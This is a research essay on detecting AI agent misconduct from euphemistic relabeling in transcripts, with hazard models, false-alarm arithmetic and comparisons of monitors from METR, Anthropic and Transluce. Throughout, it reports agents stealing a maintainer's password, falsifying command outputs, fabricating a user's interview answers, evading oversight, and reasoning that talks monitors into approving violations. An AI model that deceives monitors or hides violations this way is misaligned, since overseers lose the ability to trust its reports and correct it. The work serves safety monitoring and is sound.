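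The most practical approach is probably to have a model judge score every mention and human raters check a random sample. The sample should include notes the judge rated harmless, so that the raters can find what it missed.

How closely those human raters could agree depends on the question. The figures in this table are either Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure on which 1 is also perfect agreement:

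| Study | What raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Opposed or advocated | 0.91 |
| Friedman and colleagues | Victimized or aided | 0.73 |
| Friedman and colleagues | Harmful or helpful | 0.71 |
| Becker and colleagues | Whether a passage moralizes | 0.71 |
| *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* | Whether a passage dehumanizes | 0.48 to 0.55 |

The first three figures are inflated because Friedman and colleagues calculated them after removing scores that didn't follow the instructions and reviewing outliers. Their four raters also worked on the task for eight weeks and discussed difficult cases with the researchers. The lowest figures, from *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (2024), are the most relevant to the personhood question, but they may still be too high for agents. Of the 55 passages both raters considered dehumanizing,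 42% used animal metaphors, which are easy to spot, and only 11% denied someone's agency.

Agreement of about 0.7 therefore seems achievable for harm with training, and closer to 0.5 for personhood. Random errors in the scores tend to make a real link with violations look weaker, so a study with poor agreement that found no link would be weak evidence against the hypothesis.

### Other reasons the wording might change

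Security work often uses violent words for ordinary things. An agent "kills" a process when it stops a program, and the "victim" in an exercise may be an empty computer. Scoring the change from the agent's first description partly corrects for this, because the score doesn't rise for an agent that wrote "victim" from the start. *The Agent Knew* (2026) pairs tasks in which an action is unauthorized with matching versions in which it is authorized, to check whether a safeguard also blocks legitimate work. Researchers could use the same design as a second control by running the bug-fix task with and without permission to use the maintainer's account. If "clear the blocker" appeared just as often when the agent had permission, it would be hard to call the phrase an excuse.

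Repetition also shortens descriptions. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s with games in which one person repeatedly describes the same pictures to another. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) explains that the speaker's language becomes more efficient. It also reports training language models to form such conventions, so an agent could shorten its labels even when no rule is involved.

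One of these experiments suggests a control. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), 151 pairs of people described abstract shapes to each other. Some shapes came up repeatedly and others were new, so the researchers could separate the effect of a familiar shape from the effect of general practice. A study of agents could instead compare two people whom the agent mentions about equally often, such as the maintainer and Dana, a colleague who reported the bug but isn't in the agent's way. If Dana becomes "the ticket" while the maintainer becomes "the endpoint", the agent is probably just saving words. If the agent stops referring to the maintainer as a person but still names Dana, saving words is a poor explanation. Researchers should also mark where the agent condensed its own transcript, since a summary can drop mentions of both women at once.

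An agent may have copied a label from a user, an error message or another agent. Researchers can search the earlier transcript for the label's first appearance and analyze borrowed labels separately from those the agent came up with. Borrowed labels may still matter, but the message that contained the label could have influenced the agent in other ways, and an analyst who looked only at the agent's vocabulary could mistake that influence for an effect of the label. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) traced violations in groups of agents back through their messages and found that another agent's message was a direct part of the explanation for 74% of the violations.

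Copying also makes an experiment possible. Researchers could write "the endpoint" in a randomly chosen half of the users' messages and "the maintainer's account" in the rest. Any difference in violations would then come from the users' wording.

Groups of agents develop their own slang, as they did on the message board before the Hugging Face attack. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform built to study groups of agents running for long periods, which has produced many more examples. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) reports that the platform's latest experiment followed eight small populations over days and weeks. Nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it, but one agent would introduce a phrase and others would start using it and stop explaining it.

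The three questions would give misleading scores for some of these phrases. Agents in one population called independent reviewers "cold hands". An outsider would score that high for personhood because it reduces a reviewer to a body part, but the agents seem to have meant it as praise. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) quotes one agent describing a paper that "ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", apparently meaning that three rounds of review had improved it. Another phrase, "the ledger remembers", appeared more than 5,000 times. It was a warning that others would judge agents by their past behavior, so an obscure phrase can even serve as a reminder of a norm.

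To deal with slang, researchers can write a glossary for each population, based on how its agents use a term in harmless work, and have raters score the meaning instead of the words. They should also compare agents within the same population in the same week, because a phrase they all use, such as "cold hands", can't explain why one of them broke a rule.

Task difficulty may be the hardest confound to remove, because hard tasks both frustrate agents and tempt them to break rules. The best control is to run the same task many times and compare only those runs with each other. Even then, some runs may hit more faults than others by chance. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists ordinary faults that can contribute to an incident, such as a temporarily unavailable tool or an error message that the agent can't see. It recommends that developers keep activity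 logs and information about tools so that investigators can check for such causes. A researcher could use those logs to see whether an agent that wrote "blocker" had also run into broken tools.

### Whether wording adds anything to the obvious signs

Once every step has a score, researchers can estimate how the risk of a violation changes with the wording. A standard tool for this is a hazard model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive:

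h(t) = h0(t) exp(b x(t))

- **t** is the time, here the number of steps since the session began.
- **h(t)** is the hazard. With steps as the unit, it is roughly the chance that the agent commits its first violation at step t, given that it hasn't committed one yet.
- **h0(t)** is the baseline hazard, meaning the risk at that step for an agent whose wording hides no more than it did at the start.
- **x(t)** is the increase in the wording score since the first description. It can use only what the agent wrote before step t.
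- **b** is a number that researchers estimate from the data. If it is zero, wording has no connection with risk, and if it is positive, agents that hide more are at greater risk.
- **exp** means raising the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. This turns the score into a multiplier.

Suppose the baseline risk at some step is 0.1% and b is 0.3. The agent that now writes "clear the blocker" has an x(t) of 6, so its multiplier is exp(1.8), or about 6, and its risk at that step is 0.6%. The agent that still writes "the maintainer's account" has a multiplier of 1, so its risk stays at 0.1%.

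A session that ends without a violation still contributes data to this model, because it shows that the agent completed all of those steps without one.

The baseline can differ at every step, which controls for session length. This is necessary because agents' language changes over time anyway. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, where they could take one marshmallow immediately or wait 20 steps for two. They analyzed 84,540 runs with a similar hazard model. Among agents that gave in early, 43% explained it as an impulse or craving, compared with 16% of those that gave in late. Late explanations also contained about two and a half times as many words like "waited" and "already".

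Bogdanov and colleagues labeled explanations only from agents that gave in, so their results can't show whether an agent that complains about waiting is more likely to give in than a patient one at the same step. A monitor that treated such complaints as a warning might only be detecting how far into the run the agent is.

In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) used a statistical model closer to the one needed to study relabeling. They studied conversations in which nine AI models first answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight attempts to talk them out of it. They used the distance between the embeddings of consecutive messages as a predictor that changed over time. A sudden change predicted a much higher risk of a wrong answer, while a large total change over the conversation predicted a lower risk.

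But those were the user's messages, so the study measured changes in the pressure on the model, not in the model's own vocabulary. The effect of a sudden change also varied over the conversation, whereas the formula above assumes that b is the same at every step. Researchers can check this assumption by estimating b separately for early and late steps. Running totals can also mislead, because longer conversations have more time to accumulate change. One of the study's two main models used summaries of whole conversations, so part of the apparent benefit of gradual change may just be a result of conversations lasting longer.

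Wording then has to compete with signs that are easier to see:

h(t) = h0(t) exp(b x(t) + c f(t) + d p(t))

Here f(t) is the number of failed attempts so far, and p(t) is 1 if the agent has plainly stated that it intends to break a rule and 0 if it hasn't. Researchers estimate c and d from the data, as they do b. They should fit the model with and without x(t), the wording measure, and compare how well each version predicts violations in sessions they didn't use for fitting. If the version with x(t) does no better, a monitor can just count failures and look for sentences like "I'll use her password".

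Zhang, Febbo and Saini ran this kind of comparison in the simulated trading firm, trying to predict when a trader would withhold a tip that would have made the firm money. This happened in about 3% of decisions. They scored each predictor from 0 to 1, where random guessing would get about 0.03. A predictor given only the trader's situation, such as its rank and budget, scored 0.13. Adding the firm's public record and everything the trader had said to its colleague raised the score to 0.16, and adding the trader's private notes raised it to 0.26.

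The notes helped because they contained plain statements of intent, with phrases like "will not" and "not share", which the trader wrote moments before acting. When the researchers tried to predict withholding one round ahead, the notes did not improve the prediction. This is discouraging for early warnings based on text, but the result comes from one older model and only 34 cases of withholding. The researchers also didn't score the notes for euphemism, so they could have missed a subtler change.

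A study of relabeling should repeat its test with older wording. If the relabeling measure x(t) predicts violations only when it includes the previous step, the relabeling is part of the violation rather than an early warning of it. If x(t) still predicts violations using the agent's wording from 50 steps earlier, someone might have time to respond.

The test would also need many sessions. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per predictor, so a model with three predictors needs about 30 violations. If one session in 200 contains a violation, collecting that many would take about 6,000 sessions.

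### Rare violations and false alarms

Even a real link between wording and violations could make a poor alarm. Imagine 10,000 sessions, of which 50 contain a violation, and a flag that catches 60% of those 50 while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a violation | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Clean sessions | about 498 | about 9,452 | 9,950 |

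Someone who investigated all 528 flagged sessions would find violations in about 5.7% of them. The flag would be useful, because only 0.5% of all sessions contain a violation. But most of the flagged agents would have committed no violation, which is the same problem that the fraud detectors for earnings calls had.

Those figures assume one check per session. A monitor that reads a session as it unfolds would check repeatedly, and each check could raise a false alarm. If it makes 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a clean session, the chance that a clean session passes them all is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The monitor would flag the other 64% of clean sessions, nearly 6,400 of them, at least once. Keeping the false-alarm rate for a whole session at 5% would require a rate of no more than about 0.26% per check.

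Real checks aren't independent, because an agent that habitually says "blocker" will set off the same alarm repeatedly and one that never uses such words won't set it off at all. The true figure should therefore fall between 5% and 64%. It will be higher for longer sessions, which also give relabeling more time to develop.

A test in which many conversations fail can hide this problem. Li, Krishnan and Padman turned one of their models into an alarm that went off in 76% of the conversations that later failed, typically two turns before the failure, and in 19% of those that didn't fail. In their test, 88 of 140 conversations failed, so about 87% of the conversations with an alarm went on to fail. With the same alarm rates but only 50 failures in 10,000 sessions, that figure would be about 2%.

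When violations are more common, the same flag in the table produces a larger share of correct alarms. In the AI Security Institute's July tests, about 8% of runs contained an unsanctioned action. At that rate, 800 of 10,000 sessions would contain a violation. The flag would catch 480 of them and raise 460 false alarms, so slightly more than half of its alarms would be correct.

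## What transcript monitors catch and miss

The hypothetical flag in those calculations caught 60% of violations and wrongly flagged 5% of clean sessions. Some real monitors do better, but they look for stated intentions or dangerous actions instead of changes in wording. A model used to monitor for relabeling may also accept a euphemism as an accurate description of what the agent did.

### How much monitors catch

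*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) summarizes the early work on reading a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. Studies from 2023 found that models asked to show their work often left out their real reasons. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues argued that monitors could still be useful, and Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks too hard to do without written reasoning.

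METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports how much it helps a monitor to see an agent's reasoning. METR gave agents an ordinary task and a secret side task, such as installing software with a known security flaw. A monitor that knew only about the ordinary task read the transcript and estimated the chance that the agent was doing something else. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the runs without a side task. When the agent was GPT-5, monitors that could see its reasoning caught an average of 80% of the runs in which it completed the side task, compared with 52% for monitors that couldn't.

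Drifting agents may be harder to catch from their reasoning than METR's agents, which had been told to hide something and could mention it there. An agent that has come to think of a volunteer's account as a blocker has no secret instruction to mention. Seeing the reasoning also helped monitors much less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because they saw only a summary, or because they already caught that agent very often without it.

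*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that letting a monitor read an agent's reasoning improved detection when the agent revealed its side task there but left no evidence in its commands. The researchers still designed their main monitor to read only actions, because reasoning may be missing or misleading.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor in everyday use, a model that checks the riskier actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, before they happen. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's reasoning. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, and a second stage analyzes whatever the filter flagged more carefully.

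| Monitor | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| METR, without GPT-5's reasoning | 52% of runs | 5% of runs |
| METR, with GPT-5's reasoning | 80% of runs | 5% of runs |
| Anthropic, fast filter only | 93.4% of actions | 8.5% of actions |
| Anthropic, both stages | 83% of actions | 0.4% of actions |

METR counted whole runs and Anthropic counted single actions, so these rates aren't directly comparable. Because Anthropic's false alarm rate applies to each action, false alarms would add up over a long session. Anthropic's detection rates also come from only 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached, so the full system could plausibly miss anywhere from about 10% to 30% of such cases.

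In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the monitor might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

None of these monitors tracks whether an agent's words for the same person or system have changed. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to score the text itself on whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. But an agent could do well on both while writing "use the old credential to clear the blocker", which is easy to follow and includes every step but doesn't mention the maintainer.

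### Monitors that believe the agent

A monitor can read everything an agent did and still describe it in the agent's terms. During the Hugging Face investigation, a monitor described a malicious code change this way. An attacker had submitted the change with stolen credentials, labeled it "isolated diagnostics", and given it the equally bland title "Draft: CI diagnostics".

METR's investigators used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to find and summarize the important events in the transcripts. The summary of this event didn't clearly state that the attacker's behavior was malicious and deceptive, and METR considers it substantially misleading.

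The investigators then had a second analysis agent review the case. It said the first agent may have overstated how concerning the behavior was, because the attacker had approval from the message board and, for all the attacker knew, the repository's owner might have approved too. But the board consisted only of other agents, which had no authority over Hugging Face's code. The second analysis agent had treated the board's approval as permission, just as the attackers had.

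METR didn't see either analyst lie outright, and it had no specific evidence that either had deliberately played down the deception. But it noticed that its analysts tended to "uncritically adopt the perspective" of whichever agent they were studying, though changing the prompts helped somewhat. Some of METR's own anecdotes may therefore be too charitable to the attackers. Some of the attackers also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so analysts running on a different model might have been less sympathetic.

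METR didn't test whether the bland labels caused the analysts' mistake. The analysts had also read the attacker's reasoning and the board's messages, and any of these could have influenced them.

Monitors in METR's side-task experiment also explained away agents' misbehavior. One agent had to copy a particular phrase into a file without attracting attention. Its ordinary task was to get a password out of another model, so it tried the phrase as a guess and then saved it in its notes as a candidate password. Every monitor gave this run a low suspicion score, and some judged it reasonable debugging. In another run, GPT-4o noticed an agent using a tool that searches a computer for security flaws, but decided this could be part of the task. METR found that monitors relatively often noticed the offending behavior but did not consider it suspicious enough to flag.

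### Reasoning that argues the agent's case

Howe and Carroll tested more directly whether an agent's own account can mislead a monitor. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to do one of five things, such as comply with harmful requests or prefer an immediate payoff to a larger, later one. They then gave it written principles that demanded the opposite and asked it to reason through them before answering.

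As training went on, the models increasingly twisted the principles instead of following them. One model reasoned that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism. The researchers had rewarded the models' answers, not arguments like this, but the excuses developed anyway.

Next, they used an untrained copy of the same small model as a monitor. They showed it the principles and the answer, with or without the reasoning, and counted the cases in which it correctly rejected the answer alone but approved it when the reasoning was included. These cases became more common over training in all five tasks. With a stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, adding the reasoning changed a correct rejection to an approval in at most two of about 60 cases, however long the training had lasted.

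The researchers ran each experiment once, so they couldn't estimate how much the results would vary. The conflict was also extreme, since all of the training pushed the model in the opposite direction from every test prompt. They doubt that a leading developer would train a model only on data that contradicts its rules. Their measure covers any reasoning distorted to reach a conclusion, including misread principles and logical jumps, so it doesn't show how much euphemisms contributed.

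METR found that seeing an agent's reasoning helps monitors, while Howe and Carroll found that it can make them worse. These findings can both be true if monitors benefit from reasoning that reveals a plan but are misled by reasoning that justifies one. A euphemism is more like a justification. It is a problem even when the reasoning is an honest record, because an agent that has come to see the maintainer's account as a blocker will pass that view on to the monitor.

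Anthropic removes Claude's prose from what its monitor reads, including the descriptions Claude attaches to its commands, to keep Claude from persuading the monitor that something is "definitely agent-owned" when it isn't. In Anthropic's tests, adding Claude's messages and the results of its commands made the monitor worse at catching real overreach. Because the tests added both together, we can't tell how much of the decline came from the prose.

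A relabeling monitor can't have the agent's prose removed from its input, because the prose is what it measures. A developer could instead use two models, one to score the agent's wording without judging its actions, and another to judge the actions without reading the wording.

### Training against the signal

Even if euphemisms predict violations, penalizing them in training could remove the euphemisms and leave the violations. Suppose a model practices the bug-fix task and gets 1 point if its change is accepted. The scoring software doesn't detect stolen passwords, but it subtracts 2 points if the notes contain the word "blocker".

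| What the agent does | What it writes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the stray password | "Clear the blocker" | −1 |
| Uses the stray password | "Complete the remaining step" | 1 |
| Waits for the maintainer | "Still waiting on this blocker" | −2 |
| Waits for the maintainer | "Still waiting on the maintainer" | 0 |

Training makes high-scoring behavior more common, so the model learns to steal the password and call it something else. Doubling the penalty wouldn't help, because the theft in the second row never triggers it. The penalty also applies to an honest agent that used an ordinary programming word while it waited. If the software instead subtracted 2 points for using the password, waiting would score best no matter what the agent wrote.

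The penalty might seem to work at first. If the model hasn't yet tried stealing the password under another name, waiting scores better than stealing, so both the penalized word and the thefts become rarer. The developer might stop checking before the model tries this. A penalty could work for longer if the model had to write the forbidden text to commit the violation, as with notes for a complicated plan, but it can easily replace one euphemism with another.

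When Baker and colleagues penalized models for "bad thoughts" in an experiment published in 2025, the models learned to hide their intentions. Newer models may be able to do this more easily. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which measured how often models could control their reasoning text when told to. For reasoning of roughly a thousand tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%.

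Developers could avoid this problem by scoring agents' wording but never letting the score affect training. If the scores showed that agents often make excuses in a particular task, the developers could repair the task or penalize the forbidden action itself. They should be careful about choosing between versions of a model by their euphemism scores, since that favors versions that misbehave in plainer language. This selection pressure would be much weaker than in training, though, because a developer compares perhaps a dozen versions, while training compares many thousands of attempts.

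OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, and some evidence from the Hugging Face attack supports this policy. OpenAI reports that the agents were highly explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. METR noticed that the agents wanted to falsify their recorded actions but didn't seem interested in changing their reasoning, even though they believed a scorer would read their transcripts. METR suggests that they may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, either in training or from a paper about the test.

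Developers can also train on a model's reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses several OpenAI models whose reasoning affected their training scores in this way. The reviewer thought OpenAI's follow-up evidence removed about 80% of the concern this added about releasing the models. He still saw perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught them to stop mentioning worrying things, such as a goal of gaining power. Reading their reasoning wouldn't settle this, because the worrying parts would be missing if the training had had that effect.

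Observing a model's reasoning without penalizing it also has drawbacks. Ordinary rewards can strengthen an excuse that leads to successful cheating, and a developer who chooses not to penalize the excuse has to find the cheating some other way. Withholding penalties also doesn't guarantee that reasoning stays readable. OpenAI attributes Astra's decline to greater capability and says it put no direct pressure on the model's reasoning.

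### What to do with a flag

When an agent's description becomes vaguer, a monitor could check it against what happened:

1. A model that hasn't read the agent's prose restates the recent actions in plain words, using the log of commands and their results.
2. A second model compares this with the agent's description and lists any person, system or rule that the agent left out.
3. If something important is missing, the monitor sends both versions to a person.

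If an agent writes that it "cleared the blocker", a plain restatement might read, "Logged in with the maintainer's password, which it had found in an old file, and approved its own change." A reviewer can see the difference in seconds without reading seven hours of notes.

If the flag comes before the violation, the log won't yet contain anything wrong, so the restatement would contain only two facts, that the change needs the maintainer's approval and that she hasn't replied. The monitor could put this restatement back into the agent's notes along with the rule about other people's logins. It should do so just before the agent's next decision, because Anthropic's reminder about scope worked much better on Mythos 5 when it was the last thing the model had read.

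*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the AI research lab Transluce, describes the closest existing version of this comparison. Transluce used Claude Opus 5 to judge about 8,600 real coding sessions. For one of two measures, the judge collected the agent's claims about its work, looked for evidence in the commands and their results, and asked whether a user who read only the claims would be misled. For every case the judge considered severe, GPT-5.6 Sol argued as strongly as it could that the agent had done nothing wrong, then decided whether the verdict should stand.

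In one session, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a software project. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. After each one, the agent made up a specific choice and saved it as the user's decision. The user later asked where the answers had come from. A monitor that read only the agent's notes would have seen a successful interview, but the log contained no answers.

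Transluce found severe overselling of this kind in 1.8% of the sessions from a public dataset and 0.1% of its own. It found severe attempts to weaken review or monitoring in 1.9% of the public sessions and 0.0% of its own. These figures estimate how often agents misbehave and don't measure how many cases the judge catches.

This judge would probably still miss many euphemisms, because it looks for claims that make the work seem better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than it is. "Cleared the blocker" does none of these things, because the change did go in. A monitor for relabeling would instead have to check whether the reader could tell whose password the agent used.

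The comparison also depends on an accurate log. METR found that agents had disguised what a command did in at least 96 of the Hugging Face transcripts. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs given to its graders and monitors, whereas METR says the attempts altered outputs in the transcripts it received. Recording commands somewhere the agent can't reach would make the log safer.

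### The person who receives it

Sending a mismatch to a person helps only if that person reads it carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands during a coding session. The researchers replaced one command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while Anthropic's monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The rejection rate fell from about 17% among testers who had seen few prompts to about 5% among those who had seen 50 or more.

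People may do better with fewer, more substantial questions. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger. Still, a reviewer has more reason to stop and think when given two conflicting accounts of an afternoon's work than when asked to approve a 50th command.

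The reviewer also needs to know when to stop the agent. Axios reported that a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on June 27, but the on-call staff let the test continue.

### Cost, delay and watching actions instead

Reading transcripts closely is expensive. METR used an estimated $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free, on roughly 1,300 transcripts. That is about $300 each, but the total includes repeated analyses and experiments, so a single routine check would cost much less. Anthropic saves money by running its careful second stage only on what its fast filter flags. Howe and Carroll point out that if the first stage is a small model that accepts the agent's excuse, it won't pass the case on. A relabeling monitor's first stage would need to measure changes in wording mechanically instead of asking a small model whether the agent seems trustworthy.

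A late alert can be of little use. AISI's agents began taking unsanctioned actions on July 25, but the alert came on July 28, when security staff noticed traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The alert that led OpenAI to its agents' role came on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had locked them out, when a security tool detected unusual account activity. In both cases, the first useful sign was an action rather than a sentence in a transcript. AISI had no monitor built to watch the test as it ran, and is now adding one that can block actions as they happen.

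OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on some of the sessions from the attack and found it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company already knew those sessions were dangerous, so the test can't show how often the system would interrupt honest work.

Reasoning text is also becoming scarcer. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra tends to write less when it is doing something bad and knows that a monitor is reading, but monitors that see its actions still work reliably. Shorter notes make relabeling especially hard to measure, because that takes at least two descriptions of the same thing. If the agent writes about the maintainer's account once and then logs in, there is no change in wording to detect.

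Watching actions is the better way to stop an agent from stealing a password. Anthropic's monitor has a rule against searching for login credentials that the user never mentioned, and it can apply that rule whether the agent calls the account an endpoint, a blocker or the maintainer's. The monitor can also block the command before it runs.

Wording could still be useful earlier, while the agent is doing nothing forbidden. A flag in the fourth hour wouldn't justify ending the session, because most such flags would be false alarms. But the system could respond by requiring a person to approve any new login during the next hour. If the agent was only using ordinary programming jargon, this would only cause an occasional short wait.
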